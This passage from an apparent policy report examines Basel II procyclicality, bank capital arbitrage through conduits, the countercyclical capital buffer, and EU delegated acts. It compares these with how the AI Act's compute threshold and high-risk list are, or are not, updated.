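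Suppose a bank has 100 of loans with an estimated default probability of 1%, and 5.9 of capital, exactly what the ratings-based formula requires. In good years the estimate falls to 0.5% and the requirement to 4.2%, so the bank expands to 140 of loans on the same capital. A downturn then wipes out 1% of the loans and returns the estimate to 1%. The bank has 4.5 of capital left, enough for only 76 of loans, so it has to cut its lending by almost half. If the requirement had stayed at 5.9% throughout, its loans would have fallen from 100 to 83.

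Real banks swing much less than this, because they earn profits and usually hold more capital than the minimum. According to the ECB's *Financial Stability Review* (2009), the loop also depends on two conditions: capital requirements must rise in downturns and fall in upturns, and banks must lend less when their requirements rise. Researchers could test the first condition before Basel II took effect, but could not properly test the second until a downturn came.

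### The warnings of 2001 to 2004

In *An Academic Response to Basel II*, Daníelsson, Embrechts and colleagues (2001) warned that the proposed rules would lead banks to lend too much in booms and too little in recessions. They also objected that banks' risk models treated market risk like the weather, which forecasts cannot affect. If many banks follow similar models, they all sell at once when prices fall, which makes prices fall further.

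The main example Daníelsson and colleagues gave was the dollar's fall from 131 to 112 yen over two days in October 1998. Many banks and hedge funds had borrowed yen to buy dollar assets, and they had to unwind these positions at the same time. The example shows that crowded trades can be dangerous, but it is weak evidence against capital rules in particular, because hedge funds did not have to follow them. Daníelsson and colleagues based their claim that regulation could itself cause a crash on simulations of a simplified market.

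Kashyap and Stein (2004), in *Cyclical implications of the Basel II capital standards*, estimated how much capital requirements would rise in a downturn. They took companies that were not in default in December 1998 and calculated how much capital Basel II would have required for loans to them up to December 2002, a period of slowdown in the United States and Europe. Using Standard and Poor's credit ratings and excluding companies that defaulted, they found that requirements would generally have risen by 30% to 45%.

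The result depended heavily on the model. With a model from the consulting firm KMV that reacts faster to current conditions, the requirement rose by 83% for companies that had started with good credit but by 3% for the rest. The requirement for the riskier companies was already so high that it could hardly rise further. Banks with the safest customers could therefore face the largest increases.

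Kashyap and Stein use an example to separate the effect of Basel II from that of ordinary losses. A bank has 100 of loans and 8 of capital. Ten of the loans default and the bank recovers 55% of their value, so it loses 4.5 and has 3.5 of capital left. Basel I still requires capital of 8% on the other 90, or 7.2, which leaves the bank 3.7 short. If Basel II raises the requirement on those loans to 10%, the bank needs 9 and is 5.5 short. The shortfall is about 50% larger because Basel II ties the capital requirement to risk.

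Earlier simulations with credit ratings had produced increases of only about 15% to 20%. Kashyap and Stein suspected that the researchers had left out companies that disappeared from the data, many of which were probably in trouble. When they left out such companies too, their overall estimate fell from 31% to 20%. A Canadian simulation covering 1984 to 2003, *The New Basel Capital Accord and the Cyclical Behaviour of Bank Capital*, was less clear about whether requirements would become more volatile. By 2009, however, the ECB described a general consensus that requirements were likely to be more cyclical under Basel II.

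Defenders of the new rules answered that banks would build up spare capital in good years. Kashyap and Stein accepted that banks would hold some, but pointed out that a recession is almost by definition worse than people expected. Banks could therefore still have to cut lending, just as a household with sensible savings has to cut its spending if someone falls seriously ill.

Kashyap and Stein recommended lowering capital requirements in recessions, under a rule written in advance. For example, a regulator might reduce the minimum from 8% to 6% when economic growth drops below a set level. One objection is that this would give regulators an excuse to be lenient with failing banks. Kashyap and Stein replied that regulators would relax an unbearable rule anyway, and would have more freedom to do so arbitrarily if the terms hadn't been set beforehand. The argument is persuasive, but their original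 research was a consulting project for Deutsche Bank, which stood to benefit from lower requirements in a recession.

### German lending after Lehman Brothers failed

The failure of the American investment bank Lehman Brothers in September 2008 tested the second condition. German banks were still partway through switching to internal models. After the failure, the models' default estimates rose sharply, and so did the capital requirement for the loans they covered. Loans still under the standard method kept a fixed requirement.

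In *Procyclical Capital Regulation and Lending*, Behn, Haselmann and Wachtel (2016) compared two kinds of loans to the same company: those with capital requirements set by banks' models and those with fixed requirements. Requirements for the model-based loans rose by about 0.5 percentage points, a large change when the minimum is 8% of risk-weighted assets. Banks reduced these loans by 2.1 to 3.9 percentage points more than loans to the same company with fixed requirements.

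*Pro-Cyclical Capital Regulation and Lending* (Behn, Haselmann and Wachtel, 2013), an earlier draft with slightly different estimates, gives the details. The central comparison covered about 7,000 companies and 27,600 loans. The extra reduction was large compared with the average decline in loan size across the full data, which was a little under 4%. Banks with less capital cut their model-based loans more, as would be expected if the capital requirement was the cause.

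Companies could not easily make up for the cuts by borrowing elsewhere. Those that had borrowed only under internal models lost 5% to 10% more of their total borrowing than those that had borrowed only under the standard method. The effect was larger for whole companies than for single loans because banks cut their biggest loans the most.

The study shows that banks responded to the higher requirements by lending less. A simulation cannot show this, because it only calculates how much capital the rule requires for a fixed set of loans. A bank might raise new capital or use some of its spare capital instead of cutting lending. Lending can also fall in a recession because companies want to borrow less. Comparing different banks' loans to the same company largely rules out that explanation, since a fall in the company's demand should affect all its lenders.

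The banks might still have chosen to move certain kinds of loan to internal models first. But they had agreed the order with their supervisor by 2006, before the crisis. They generally started with industries in which they lent heavily and, according to the draft, they cut lending less in those industries. Starting with those industries would have made the effect look smaller instead of creating it.

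The study is strong evidence that a rule based on current risk can deepen a credit shortage, but weaker evidence about how such a rule affects a boom. It covers only the downturn half of the loop, in one country after one severe shock, and does not establish that falling requirements before 2008 caused too much lending. Some of the lending cuts may also have made individual banks safer, a benefit the study did not measure.

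The draft also gives a reason supervisors could underestimate the problem. The average risk weight on model-based loans rose until the second quarter of 2009 and then fell for about a year. If the banks had kept the same loans, the average would have kept rising. It fell largely because they had cut back most on loans whose risk weights had gone up, so the improvement in the figures was partly a sign of the credit shortage.

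### Arbitrage under Basel I

Basel I avoided most of this cyclicality by fixing its risk weights, but the fixed weights had a serious blind spot. Ordinary loans to companies all had a weight of 100%, whether the borrower was strong or close to failure. A bank could therefore sell its safest loans, keep the risky ones that paid more interest, and report the same capital ratio.

Banks soon found more elaborate ways to game the rules. In *Emerging Problems with the Basel Capital Accord* (2000), David Jones of the Federal Reserve described how they used securitisation, in which a bank moves loans into a separate legal entity, or vehicle, that pays for them by selling securities to investors. He called this kind of gaming "regulatory capital arbitrage".

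Suppose a bank had $100 of loans, which required $8 of capital, and losses were very unlikely to exceed $3. If the bank moved the loans into a separate vehicle but promised to cover the first $3 of losses, it kept nearly all the risk but needed only $3 of capital, because American rules limited the requirement to the most the bank could lose. If the vehicle made the loans from the start, the bank's promise counted as a guarantee to someone else, and the requirement fell to 8% of $3, or 24 cents.

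Jones found that by March 1998 the ten largest American bank holding companies had more than $200 billion of securitisations outstanding, excluding mortgages, equal to over a quarter of their risk-weighted loans. He did not consider all of this arbitrage harmful, because it let banks keep making safe loans for which the standard requirement was far too high. In those cases it partly corrected a crude rule that the Committee had not yet revised. But banks could use arbitrage just as well for loans whose requirement was about right.

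A 1999 review of the first accord's effects, written for the Basel Committee by Jackson, Furfine and colleagues, found that the average capital ratio of major banks in the Group of Ten countries rose from 9.3% in 1988 to 11.2% in 1996. Some of the increase was real, because many banks had raised new capital, but it was impossible to tell from the ratio alone how much of the rest came from arbitrage. Gordy and Howells (2004) considered the Basel I ratios of large banks unreliable for this reason.

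Basel II was partly an attempt to remove the blind spot by tying each loan's weight more closely to its risk, but this also made capital requirements more likely to rise in a recession. *Basel and procyclicality*, another study that simulated the new rules, says that capital regulation in general "bites in downturns, but fails to restrain in booms", and that making it more sensitive to risk leaves more room for procyclicality.

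### Vehicles that moved assets but kept the risk

The most expensive blind spot involved conduits, vehicles that banks set up to hold assets off their balance sheets. A conduit typically bought loans or securities that would be repaid over three to five years, and funded them with asset-backed commercial paper, a form of borrowing that it usually had to repay within 30 days. It therefore had to find new lenders constantly.

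*Securitization without risk transfer* (Acharya, Schnabl and Suarez, 2013) examines conduits that issued asset-backed commercial paper from 2001 to 2009. The amount of this debt doubled from $650 billion in January 2004 to $1.3 trillion in July 2007. Investors considered it safe because banks promised to repay them if a conduit could not.

Most of the promises were "liquidity guarantees", which in theory did not cover assets in default. But the contracts generally defined default by a measure that changed slowly, such as the share of borrowers behind on their payments. The commercial paper almost always came due before the assets officially defaulted, so the bank bore the loss. American regulators still required at most a tenth of the capital they would have required for the same assets on the bank's balance sheet. For $100 of loans with a 100% risk weight, that meant at most 80 cents instead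 of $8.

On 9 August 2007 the French bank BNP Paribas stopped withdrawals from three funds that held mortgage securities. Within a day, the interest that conduits paid on overnight borrowing jumped from 0.1 to 1.5 percentage points above the rate between banks. Their outstanding commercial paper fell to $833 billion by December. Investors who held paper with a liquidity guarantee got all their money back, and only 2.5% of the paper outstanding in July 2007 had defaulted by the end of 2008. Acharya and colleagues estimate that commercial banks lost roughly $68 billion to $204 billion, assuming that the assets lost 5% to 15% of their value.

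Saving capital was probably a major reason banks set up the conduits. Banks with less equity relative to their total assets issued more paper with liquidity guarantees, and the same bank issued more when its equity ratio was lower. The link with the official capital ratio was much weaker, which makes sense if banks were using the guarantees to keep that ratio steady while their equity fell relative to their assets. Paper whose guarantees did not reduce the capital requirement had no link with the equity ratio. Banks in Spain and Portugal, where regulators did not allow the reduction, sponsored no conduits.

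The timing of the rules supports the same explanation. Growth stalled in 2001, when regulators considered raising the requirement after the energy company Enron collapsed with large debts in similar vehicles. It resumed after American regulators made the favourable treatment permanent in July 2004. Regulators had therefore recognised the problem and decided against a large increase three years before the run.

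### The countercyclical buffer

The Basel Committee's main remedy for procyclicality was the countercyclical buffer, extra capital that authorities can require in credit booms and release in downturns. The Committee's *Guidance for national authorities operating the countercyclical capital buffer* (2010) uses the credit-to-GDP gap as a guide for setting the buffer. Authorities calculate this gap, in percentage points, by dividing a country's total lending to households and companies by its GDP and subtracting the ratio's long-term trend.

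The suggested buffer is zero up to a gap of 2 points and 2.5% of risk-weighted assets from 10 points upwards. In between it rises in a straight line:

buffer = 2.5% × (gap − 2) ÷ 8

If lending is 156% of GDP and the trend is 150%, the gap is 6 points and the suggested buffer is 1.25%. A bank with $100 billion of risk-weighted assets would need another $1.25 billion of capital. Authorities normally give banks up to a year's notice of an increase, but can release the buffer at once.

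The guide is not binding. *Crisis Aftermath* quotes the Committee as saying, while preparing the buffer, that the buffer "could not be implemented as a strict rules-based regime" because no indicator was reliable enough. National authorities therefore use their own judgement, so they can correct a false signal but can also do nothing.

Many countries left the countercyclical capital buffer at zero. Switzerland was the first to use it, from 2013, and applied it only to home loans. Christoph Basten found in *Higher Bank Capital Requirements and Mortgage Pricing* (2020) that Swiss banks with little spare capital, and those that specialised in mortgages, raised their mortgage rates more than other banks did. When the pandemic began in early 2020, the United States had never set the buffer above zero, and France was the only one of the largest euro-area economies with a rate above zero in force.

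| Jurisdiction | Rate in force in early March 2020 | Rate after release |
|---|---|---|
| Sweden | 2.5% | 0% |
| Norway | 2.5% | 1% |
| Hong Kong | 2% | 1% |
| United Kingdom | 1% | 0% |
| Denmark | 1% | 0% |
| France | 0.25% | 0% |
| United States | 0% | Nothing to release |

The releases were extremely fast by the standards of bank regulation. The Bank of England cut the British countercyclical capital buffer rate to zero on 11 March 2020, with immediate effect. Three months earlier it had decided to raise the rate to 2%, an increase due to take effect in December 2020. The Bank estimated that the cut would support up to £190 billion of lending to businesses, though this was a calculation of how much banks could lend, not how much they did.

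The effect of the buffer releases is hard to isolate because governments guaranteed loans and central banks lent cheaply at the same time. *Caution: Do Not Cross!* (Couaillier and colleagues, 2022) offers indirect evidence. It found that euro-area banks with little capital above their required buffers lent less during the pandemic than banks with more. This suggests that banks are reluctant to use buffers that remain in place, and that releasing a buffer can support lending.

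Better evidence that such a buffer can help in a downturn comes from an older Spanish rule. From 2000, Spain made banks set money aside in good years for losses that had not yet appeared. *Macroprudential Policy, Countercyclical Bank Capital Buffers, and Credit Supply* (Jiménez et al., 2017) found that banks with larger reserves of this kind cut lending to companies less when the crisis came. The reserves did less to restrain Spain's housing boom, and they were far too small to prevent it or the banking crisis that followed.

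### Is the credit gap a good signal?

Rafael Repullo and Jesús Saurina argued in *The Countercyclical Capital Buffer of Basel III* (2011) that the credit-to-GDP gap could make the rules more procyclical. In most of the countries they studied, the gap tended to be high when economic growth was low. Lending usually falls more slowly than output, so the ratio can rise at the start of a recession.

The suggested buffer can rise in a recession even when borrowing does not. Suppose a country has credit of 150, GDP of 100 and a trend credit-to-GDP ratio of 148%. The gap is 2 points and the suggested buffer is zero. If GDP then falls by 5% while lending and the trend stay the same, the ratio rises to 158% and the gap to almost 10 points. The suggested buffer rises to nearly 2.5%, just as banks are about to face losses. Authorities that released their buffers in 2020 had to rely on other evidence.

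The gap can also be too low for years after a crisis. A long boom raises the estimated trend, so fairly heavy borrowing later looks modest. Britain's gap was negative when the Bank of England raised its buffer in 2018, so following the guide would have kept the rate at zero. The trend is also hard to estimate at the time, because each new year of data can change the estimate for earlier years.

Researchers at the Bank for International Settlements defended the measure in *The credit-to-GDP gap and countercyclical capital buffers*. They accepted many of the criticisms but argued that others were based on a misunderstanding of the buffer's purpose, which is to protect banks from the build-up of financial risk, not to smooth every recession. They found the gap to be a robust single indicator of growing vulnerability across many countries and past crises.

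This defence answers the complaint about ordinary recessions well, since banking crises are much rarer and a measure can predict them without following the business cycle. It does not make the gap a good guide to when to release the buffer. The defence also relies on past crises, and the next one may not involve a similar rise in lending. Behn and colleagues doubted that the buffer would have helped in Germany in 2008, because the shock came from abroad and the authorities could not have foreseen it.

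Several regulators have since begun to set a buffer in normal conditions, without waiting for a warning signal. The Bank of England aims for 2%, and the Netherlands has required the same since May 2024. A buffer set this way is less precise than one that follows the credit cycle, but the authorities can release it even in a crisis they did not predict.

### Why calls for revision come late

Daníelsson and colleagues published their warning in May 2001. The Committee issued its guidance on the buffer in December 2010, and the Basel III timetable phased the buffer in from January 2016, though a few countries, including Switzerland, had started earlier. By that timetable, the phase-in began more than fourteen years after the warning, and recognizing the problem and deciding how to respond took nearly ten of those years.

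Part of the reason is that regulators' figures looked excellent. No bank insured by the FDIC failed in 2005 or 2006. In Britain, supervisors approved Northern Rock's internal models in June 2007, and the following month the mortgage lender announced a 30% increase in its interim dividend because it expected to need less capital. In September its depositors queued to withdraw their money. Northern Rock depended heavily on short-term borrowing from financial markets, a risk that its capital ratio did not measure. Silicon Valley Bank's capital ratio likewise did not reflect its later losses on government bonds.

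The case for revising a rule is harder to make while the rule's own measure shows good figures, because supervisors have no losses to cite, banks can argue that the existing rule is already too strict, and politicians see little reason to restrict lending while voters are benefiting from it. If an authority waits until the figures worsen and then tightens the rule at once, it may deepen the credit shortage. The best time to raise requirements is therefore while the figures are still good.

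Hindsight makes the warnings look more obvious than they were. Low measured risk often means that risk really is low, and a regulator that tightened its rules after every good year would impose large costs for little benefit. Regulators need information that does not come from the measure they are checking. For example, the growth of conduits showed up in the Federal Reserve's published data on commercial paper, even though they barely affected banks' capital ratios. That growth, a doubling in three and a half years, could have triggered a review of the 2004 decision, but no rule tied a review to it.

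Any countercyclical rule for AI would also need an indicator that developers' own test results could not keep low. A review on a fixed date also has the advantage of happening even in years when nobody sees a reason to ask for one.

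## Delegated acts and emergency amendments: how fast, and used for what

An authority can sometimes change a rule without a full legislative procedure. In the EU, the main way to do this is a delegated act. Since 2024 the Commission has used delegated acts three times on the trading-book rules, twice to delay them and once to soften them. Both delaying acts appeared in the Official Journal 99 days after the Commission adopted them. The AI Act gave the Commission similar powers from August 2024, including the power to change the compute threshold, which was still at its original figure in late 2026.

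### How a delegated act becomes law

Article 290 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union allows a law to give the Commission power to supplement or amend only the law's "non-essential elements". The law must define the objectives, content, scope and duration of that power. The treaty does not define what is essential, but the EU's Court of Justice reserves political choices for the legislature. In 2012, in a case about an older kind of delegation, the court annulled a Council decision on sea patrols because it gave border guards enforcement powers that only the legislature could grant.

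The Commission drafts the act, consults experts from the member states and normally invites public comments for four weeks. It then adopts the act and notifies Parliament and the Council, and this notification starts the period in which either can object. Two months is common, but the AI Act and the trading-book rules allow three, and either institution can extend the period by another three. If neither objects, the act is published in the Official Journal and takes effect.

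Blocking a delegated act is difficult. Parliament needs a majority of all its members, 361 out of 720, so an absence has the same effect as a vote against blocking. The Council needs 20 of the 27 governments, representing at least 65% of the EU's population. Neither institution can amend the act, though either can revoke the Commission's power to adopt future ones.

The European Parliament and the Council can also shorten the wait by telling the Commission early that they will not object. In June 2020 they did this for a temporary cut in the amount banks must deduct from their capital for uncertain asset prices, and the act was in the Official Journal 28 days after adoption. Some EU laws have an urgency procedure that lets an act apply at once, with objections afterwards, but the AI Act does not.

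### Two delays and a discount for the trading-book rules

The EU's 2024 banking law was meant to apply the Basel Committee's new trading-book rules from January 2025. It also let the Commission postpone the rules by up to two years and adjust them for up to three if other countries' delays or departures from the standard put EU banks at a disadvantage. The Commission adopted the first postponement 15 days after the law entered into force.

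| Adopted | Published | Effect | Commission's reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 July 2024 | 31 October 2024 | Start moved to January 2026 | The US had neither applied the rules nor made clear when it would |
| 12 June 2025 | 19 September 2025 | Start moved to January 2027 | Further delays abroad |
| 4 June 2026 | After an objection period of three to six months | Softer rules from January 2027 to December 2029 | US dates and final rules still uncertain; other countries had departed from the standard |

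In the European Commission's *Commission proposes to postpone by one additional year the market risk prudential* (2025), the commissioner for financial services, Maria Luís Albuquerque, said that the EU "shall not participate in a race-to-the-bottom". Yet matching every foreign delay can have much the same effect. Canada and Japan had already applied the rules by mid-2024, so the Commission was matching the slower countries that mattered most to its banks.

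By 2026 the European Commission had used up its two years of postponement, so it kept the January 2027 start date and used its power to adjust the rules. The most important change in its *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) .../... amending Regulation (EU) No 575/2013* (2026) is an optional multiplier for any bank whose capital requirement would rise.

Suppose a bank needs €1 billion of capital for market risk under the old rules and would need €1.3 billion under the new ones. A multiplier of about 0.77, which the bank recalculates every three months, brings the requirement back to €1 billion. If a second bank's requirement falls from €1 billion to €0.8 billion, it keeps the reduction. Together the banks need €1.8 billion, compared with €2 billion under the old rules and €2.1 billion under the new rules without the multiplier.

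The Commission justifies the new rules by saying that banks had too little capital to cover trading losses in the 2008 crisis. But with the multiplier, until 2030 no bank would have to hold more capital for market risk than the old rules require. The old rules are still based on the stopgap that the Basel Committee agreed in July 2009.

The act also suspends a check on internal models for three years. The new rules require a bank to show that its model's profits and losses for a trading desk match the desk's results closely enough. A desk that fails must use the standard method. Under the act, failing would have no direct effect on the capital requirement. The Commission argues that desks can fail the test even when their models are sound, and that other countries also use it only for monitoring. Even if the Commission is right, the suspension weakens protection against the gaming that researchers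 found in earlier models.

Preparing this act took much longer than the objection period. The Commission consulted its expert group in October 2025, opened a two-month public consultation in November and adopted the text the following June. Even if neither Parliament nor the Council extended the objection period, it would not end until September, ten months after the consultation opened. Also in November, the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, which both Parliament and the Council had to approve and which became law within about eight months. The banking act contained far more technical detail than the Omnibus's change of dates, but the comparison shows that a delegated act is quick only after the Commission has decided what to put in it.

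### The emergency changes of 2020

Crisis amendments can be even faster. On 27 March 2020, 16 days after the World Health Organization described COVID-19 as a pandemic, the governors who oversee the Basel Committee delayed the target date for the final Basel III package by a year to give banks and supervisors more time. They did not need to hold a public consultation.

The EU then amended its banking law through the ordinary legislative procedure. The Commission proposed the changes on 28 April, and they entered into force 60 days later, on 27 June. The full legislative process was therefore faster than either of the Commission's own trading-book delays, which took 99 days from adoption to publication alone.

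Nearly all the changes eased the requirements on banks. Parliament and the Council brought forward a capital discount on small-business loans, already agreed for 2021, and postponed an extra leverage requirement for the largest banks by a year. They let banks leave some unrealised losses on government bonds out of their capital calculations until the end of 2022. They also let supervisors ignore back-testing exceptions from 2020 and 2021 that did not result from flaws in the bank's model.

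Loosening the rules was a reasonable response to a sudden recession, but ending the relief is harder. In April 2020 the Federal Reserve let large banks leave government bonds and central bank deposits out of their leverage ratios. It let the exemption expire on schedule in March 2021, although banks wanted an extension. The EU's relief for losses on government bonds also expired on time, but lawmakers used the 2024 banking law to bring it back until the end of 2025. By then the losses came mainly from higher interest rates, not the pandemic.

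### The AI Act's delegated powers

The AI Act originally gave the Commission delegated powers in twelve paragraphs, covering subjects from technical documentation to the classification of models. In the Digital Omnibus, the European Parliament and Council added two more. The original powers run for five years from August 2024 and renew automatically unless Parliament or the Council opposes it. The most important for keeping the Act up to date are these:

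| Power | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Add, change or remove high-risk uses | List unchanged when the Commission reviewed it in May |
| Change the compute threshold, or add benchmarks and indicators | Threshold still 10²⁵ in late November |
| Change the criteria for designating individual models | Low priority in February |
| Limit duties that duplicate product-safety law | New in July; act due by 2 August 2027 |
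| Change the categories used to approve outside testing bodies | New in July |

The Commission can use its power over duplicated duties only to lighten the Act's requirements. It may do so where product-safety law already provides equal or better protection, and the overall level of protection must not fall. According to the Act's recitals, the aim is to reduce duplication and administrative work. This power has a deadline, whereas the Commission must change the compute threshold only "when necessary", so the Act puts more time pressure on removing overlaps than on keeping the threshold current.

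The Commission can add a high-risk use by delegated act only if the use falls within one of the eight areas already in Annex III and is at least as risky as the uses already there. To remove one, it must show that the use no longer poses a high risk and that removal would not reduce overall protection. Under the European Commission's *Article 112*, the Commission has until August 2028 to report on whether the areas need changing, and Parliament and the Council would have to make any change.

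The Act also requires the Commission to review the high-risk uses and the banned practices every year. The first review, the European Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026), came out on 20 May 2026, more than 21 months after the Act entered into force. The Commission had put its questions to the member states in May and June 2025, so their answers were about a year old. Many saw no need to change the high-risk list and thought it premature to judge rules that did not yet apply and for which the Commission had not finished its guidelines.

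That makes sense for judging whether the rules work, but not for finding out whether new dangers have appeared, because an unlisted use can cause harm whether or not the high-risk duties have begun. The consultation on banned practices shows the problem. Most of the member states at the meeting in May 2025 saw no need for new bans. Thirteen months later, Parliament and the Council approved the Digital Omnibus bans on non-consensual intimate images and child sexual abuse material, but the consultation had not prompted these bans.

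One member state suggested considering a ban on AI systems intended to develop or spread malware. The Commission replied that existing EU law seemed to cover the risk, and marked the idea for monitoring. A ban worded that way would probably have missed the general-purpose models behind the cyber incidents of 2026, because their developers did not build them for that purpose. Also, only legislation can change the list of bans.

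### The dispute over updating the threshold

Negotiators settled on the 10²⁵ threshold in December 2023, and the Commission has been considering a change since at least the summer of 2025. MLex's *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* reported then that the Commission would brief governments in September on its plans. In October the Commission's research centre published the study by Erben and colleagues, who wanted regular reviews of the threshold and continuing advice from expert groups.

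An internal Commission note from early February 2026 listed a review of the threshold among the year's priorities, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). Procedures for enforcing the rules on general-purpose models were at the top of the list. Experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update the threshold, but by April it still had not committed to doing so, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*. The rules became enforceable in August with the threshold unchanged.

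The word "shall" in the European Commission's edition of the Act makes updating the threshold sound compulsory. But in its questions and answers on general-purpose models, the Commission says it "may" update the threshold, either by changing the number or by adding further thresholds. The two wordings are compatible because the Commission judges when an update is necessary, but they make it hard to say that it has missed an obligation.

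The main argument for raising the number is that it would let a small staff concentrate on the most capable models. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) summarises a *New York Times* report that the AI Office's safety unit had only about 40 people.

Keeping the present threshold would make the law more predictable for developers, who may have organised their testing around it. It could also be safer, since an older model can still help an attacker. If a higher threshold excluded such a model, the Commission could designate it individually, but would have to make the case itself, because only models above the threshold are presumed to have high-impact capabilities.

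Even experts find it hard to choose a number that will last. Erben and colleagues noted that their recommendations would probably have been different had they written their study a year earlier. They attributed this to the arrival of reasoning models, whose developers mostly keep their training methods secret. Regulators may never act if they wait for a stable method, but they will confuse the companies they regulate if they revise the rules after every technical change.

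Nearly all of the delay comes before the Commission adopts an act, and the objection period adds very little. If training compute grows fivefold a year, it grows by about half in the 99 days between the adoption and publication of the trading-book delays. With a three-month extension, it would slightly more than double. At the same rate, it would have grown about 125-fold in the three years since negotiators chose the 10²⁵ threshold.

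Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, complained in autumn 2026 that the Commission's working methods were unsuited to such fast change. The trading-book delays suggest a narrower problem, because the Commission acted within weeks when a fixed date was approaching and large banks faced a cost. The AI threshold has no comparable date. If the Commission does nothing, the existing threshold stays in force, and the companies it covers already have to comply.

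### Do fast routes mostly relax rules?

The banking cases suggest that governments use fast procedures mainly to postpone or relax rules. Outside banking, delegated acts serve more varied purposes, as four attempts to tighten EU rules show.

| Delegated act | Adopted | Published | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liquidity requirement for banks | 10 October 2014 | 17 January 2015 | Applied from October 2015 |
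| Limits on four plastic softeners in electrical equipment | 31 March 2015 | 4 June 2015 | Applied to most products from July 2019 |
| List of 23 countries and territories with weak money-laundering controls | 13 February 2019 | – | Council objected on 7 March 2019 |
| Cancer warning for titanium dioxide powder | 4 October 2019 | 18 February 2020 | Applied from October 2021; EU courts annulled it |

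The liquidity requirement is the closest comparison because it also applies to banks. It made them hold enough cash and easily sold assets to survive 30 days of stress. It was published 99 days after adoption, the same interval as for each trading-book delay, so the procedure took no longer for a stricter rule than for a postponement. But banks then had more than eight months to prepare, and the requirement started at 60% of its full level and reached 100% only in 2018.

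The plastic softeners show the same difference more clearly. The Commission took only 65 days from adoption to publication, but gave most manufacturers another four years to comply. A delay or exemption can take effect as soon as it is published, whereas companies usually need time to meet a stricter requirement. Counting only the days until publication therefore makes tightening rules quickly look easier than it is.

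Stricter acts also attract more determined opponents. The money-laundering list would have made EU banks check transactions involving Saudi Arabia and several US territories more closely. The Saudi and American governments protested, and the member states unanimously rejected the list within 22 days, saying that the Commission had not drawn it up transparently. The Commission adopted a new method and a different list in May 2020. Manufacturers sued over the titanium dioxide warning, and the EU's General Court annulled it in November 2022 because the Commission had relied on a study that was not reliable enough. The Court of Justice upheld that judgment in August 2025.

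Companies that benefit from a looser rule have no reason to sue, and members of the public who might be worse off rarely have standing in the EU courts. This gives officials a reason to prefer loosening rules over tightening them, even when the written procedure is the same for both.

What the legislature chose to delegate probably matters more. Parliament and the Council created the trading-book power to protect EU banks if foreign regulators fell behind, so its use to give those banks relief is unsurprising. EU chemicals law lets the Commission act when scientists find a new hazard, which more often leads to stricter rules. The direction varies even there, since under the law on electrical equipment the Commission has mostly granted temporary exemptions, but in December 2021 it ended those that allowed mercury in most fluorescent lamps.

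The cases are also a biased sample. The banking examples come from a pandemic and a period when the United States was reconsidering its rules, both of which favoured relief. The four stricter acts are well-known examples, not randomly selected ones. Testing the hypothesis properly would require classifying hundreds of delegated acts by whether they tightened or loosened the rules, then comparing them with ordinary laws on the same subjects.

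The AI threshold is a counter-example. Raising it to 10²⁶ would release many models from the heavier duties, and both governments and experts wanted an update, but the Commission did not use the fast route to loosen or tighten the rule. The Digital Omnibus also complicates the hypothesis, since lawmakers used one quick amendment both to postpone the high-risk duties and to add the new bans.

### Democratic control and legal certainty

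Elected politicians have some control over delegated acts, although a common objection is that they have too little. In the trading-book case, the Commission moved the January 2025 start only weeks after they had approved it. But they had also written and voted for the power to move it, with a two-year limit, and the Commission had to change its approach when it reached that limit. The Council's rejection of the money-laundering list shows that a veto is a real possibility. However, Parliament and the Council can only accept or reject an act as a whole, so a majority that liked the longer preparation time in the 2026 act but wanted to keep the test of internal models would have to give up one of them.

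Changing one part of a law quickly can also make it inconsistent with the rest. When the Commission postponed the new capital calculation in 2024, it did not postpone the new definition of which assets belong in the trading book. Banks risked having to apply the new definition in some calculations and the old one in others. On 12 August 2024, the European Banking Authority (EBA) responded with a "no-action letter" advising supervisors not to prioritise enforcement of the new boundary. It kept the letter in force when the Commission postponed the rules again, together with guidance on the output floor, currency positions and reporting.

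The letter was practical, but banks had to rely on a promise that supervisors would not enforce a legal requirement. They also had to keep their old internal models running for longer than planned. In the recitals to the second delay, reproduced in Europalov's *Delegert kommisjonsforordning (EU) 2025/1496* (2025), the Commission asks supervisors to be flexible about those models, so that a bank's capital requirement does not rise unless its market risk does. Banks also had to keep reporting figures under both the old and the new methods.

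Changing the AI threshold would raise fewer problems of this kind, because it is a single number that determines who has to comply. The main difficulty would be models already on the market. If the Commission lowered the threshold, a developer might have to run safety tests and report incidents for a model it had finished a year earlier, so the act would need a transition period. If the Commission raised it, somebody would have to clarify what happens to investigations already under way.

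Delegated acts are restricted to non-essential elements of a law, which is the most serious limit on their use for AI. If the weak point is the duty to report incidents or the exemption for testing before release, a new threshold will not fix it. Parliament and the Council could delegate more in a future amendment, but the Court of Justice would probably expect them to decide for themselves when a company must stop or disclose its work, because that is a political choice.

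## Supervisory discretion: what supervisors did with it

A delegated act changes a rule for every firm it covers, but a supervisor can change its requirements for a single firm without changing the rule. This doesn't need a vote in parliament, so it should be the fastest way to deal with a new risk. Bank supervisors have sometimes used this discretion within weeks, but they have also known about serious weaknesses for more than a year without getting them fixed.

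### Three tools for acting on one bank

Basel II has three "pillars": formulas that produce a bank's minimum capital requirement, supervisory review, and public disclosure. Under the second pillar, a supervisor can demand extra capital for risks that the formulas miss, such as heavy lending to one industry or losses when interest rates rise. The European Central Bank (ECB) sets this extra requirement for each large bank in the euro area, and the average in recent years has been a little over 2% of risk-weighted assets. If the ECB raises the requirement from 2% to 2.5% for a bank with €100 billion of risk-weighted assets, the bank needs another €500 million of capital.

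Sweden used the second pillar to correct internal models years before the Basel Committee agreed on its own remedy, the output floor, in December 2017. Swedish banks' models gave home loans an average risk weight of well under 10%, because few borrowers had defaulted on their mortgages. The Swedish supervisor proposed a floor of 15% in November 2012, applied it from May 2013 and in 2014 decided to raise it to 25%. The Swedish floor covered only home loans, though. Because it applied to every Swedish bank with a mortgage model, it was practically a general rule, adopted without the usual procedure for making one.

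The ECB moved much more slowly on loans to companies that already had heavy debts. In May 2017 it told banks how it expected them to limit this lending. Many carried on, and the ECB first demanded extra capital from some of them in its 2022 review, more than five years later.

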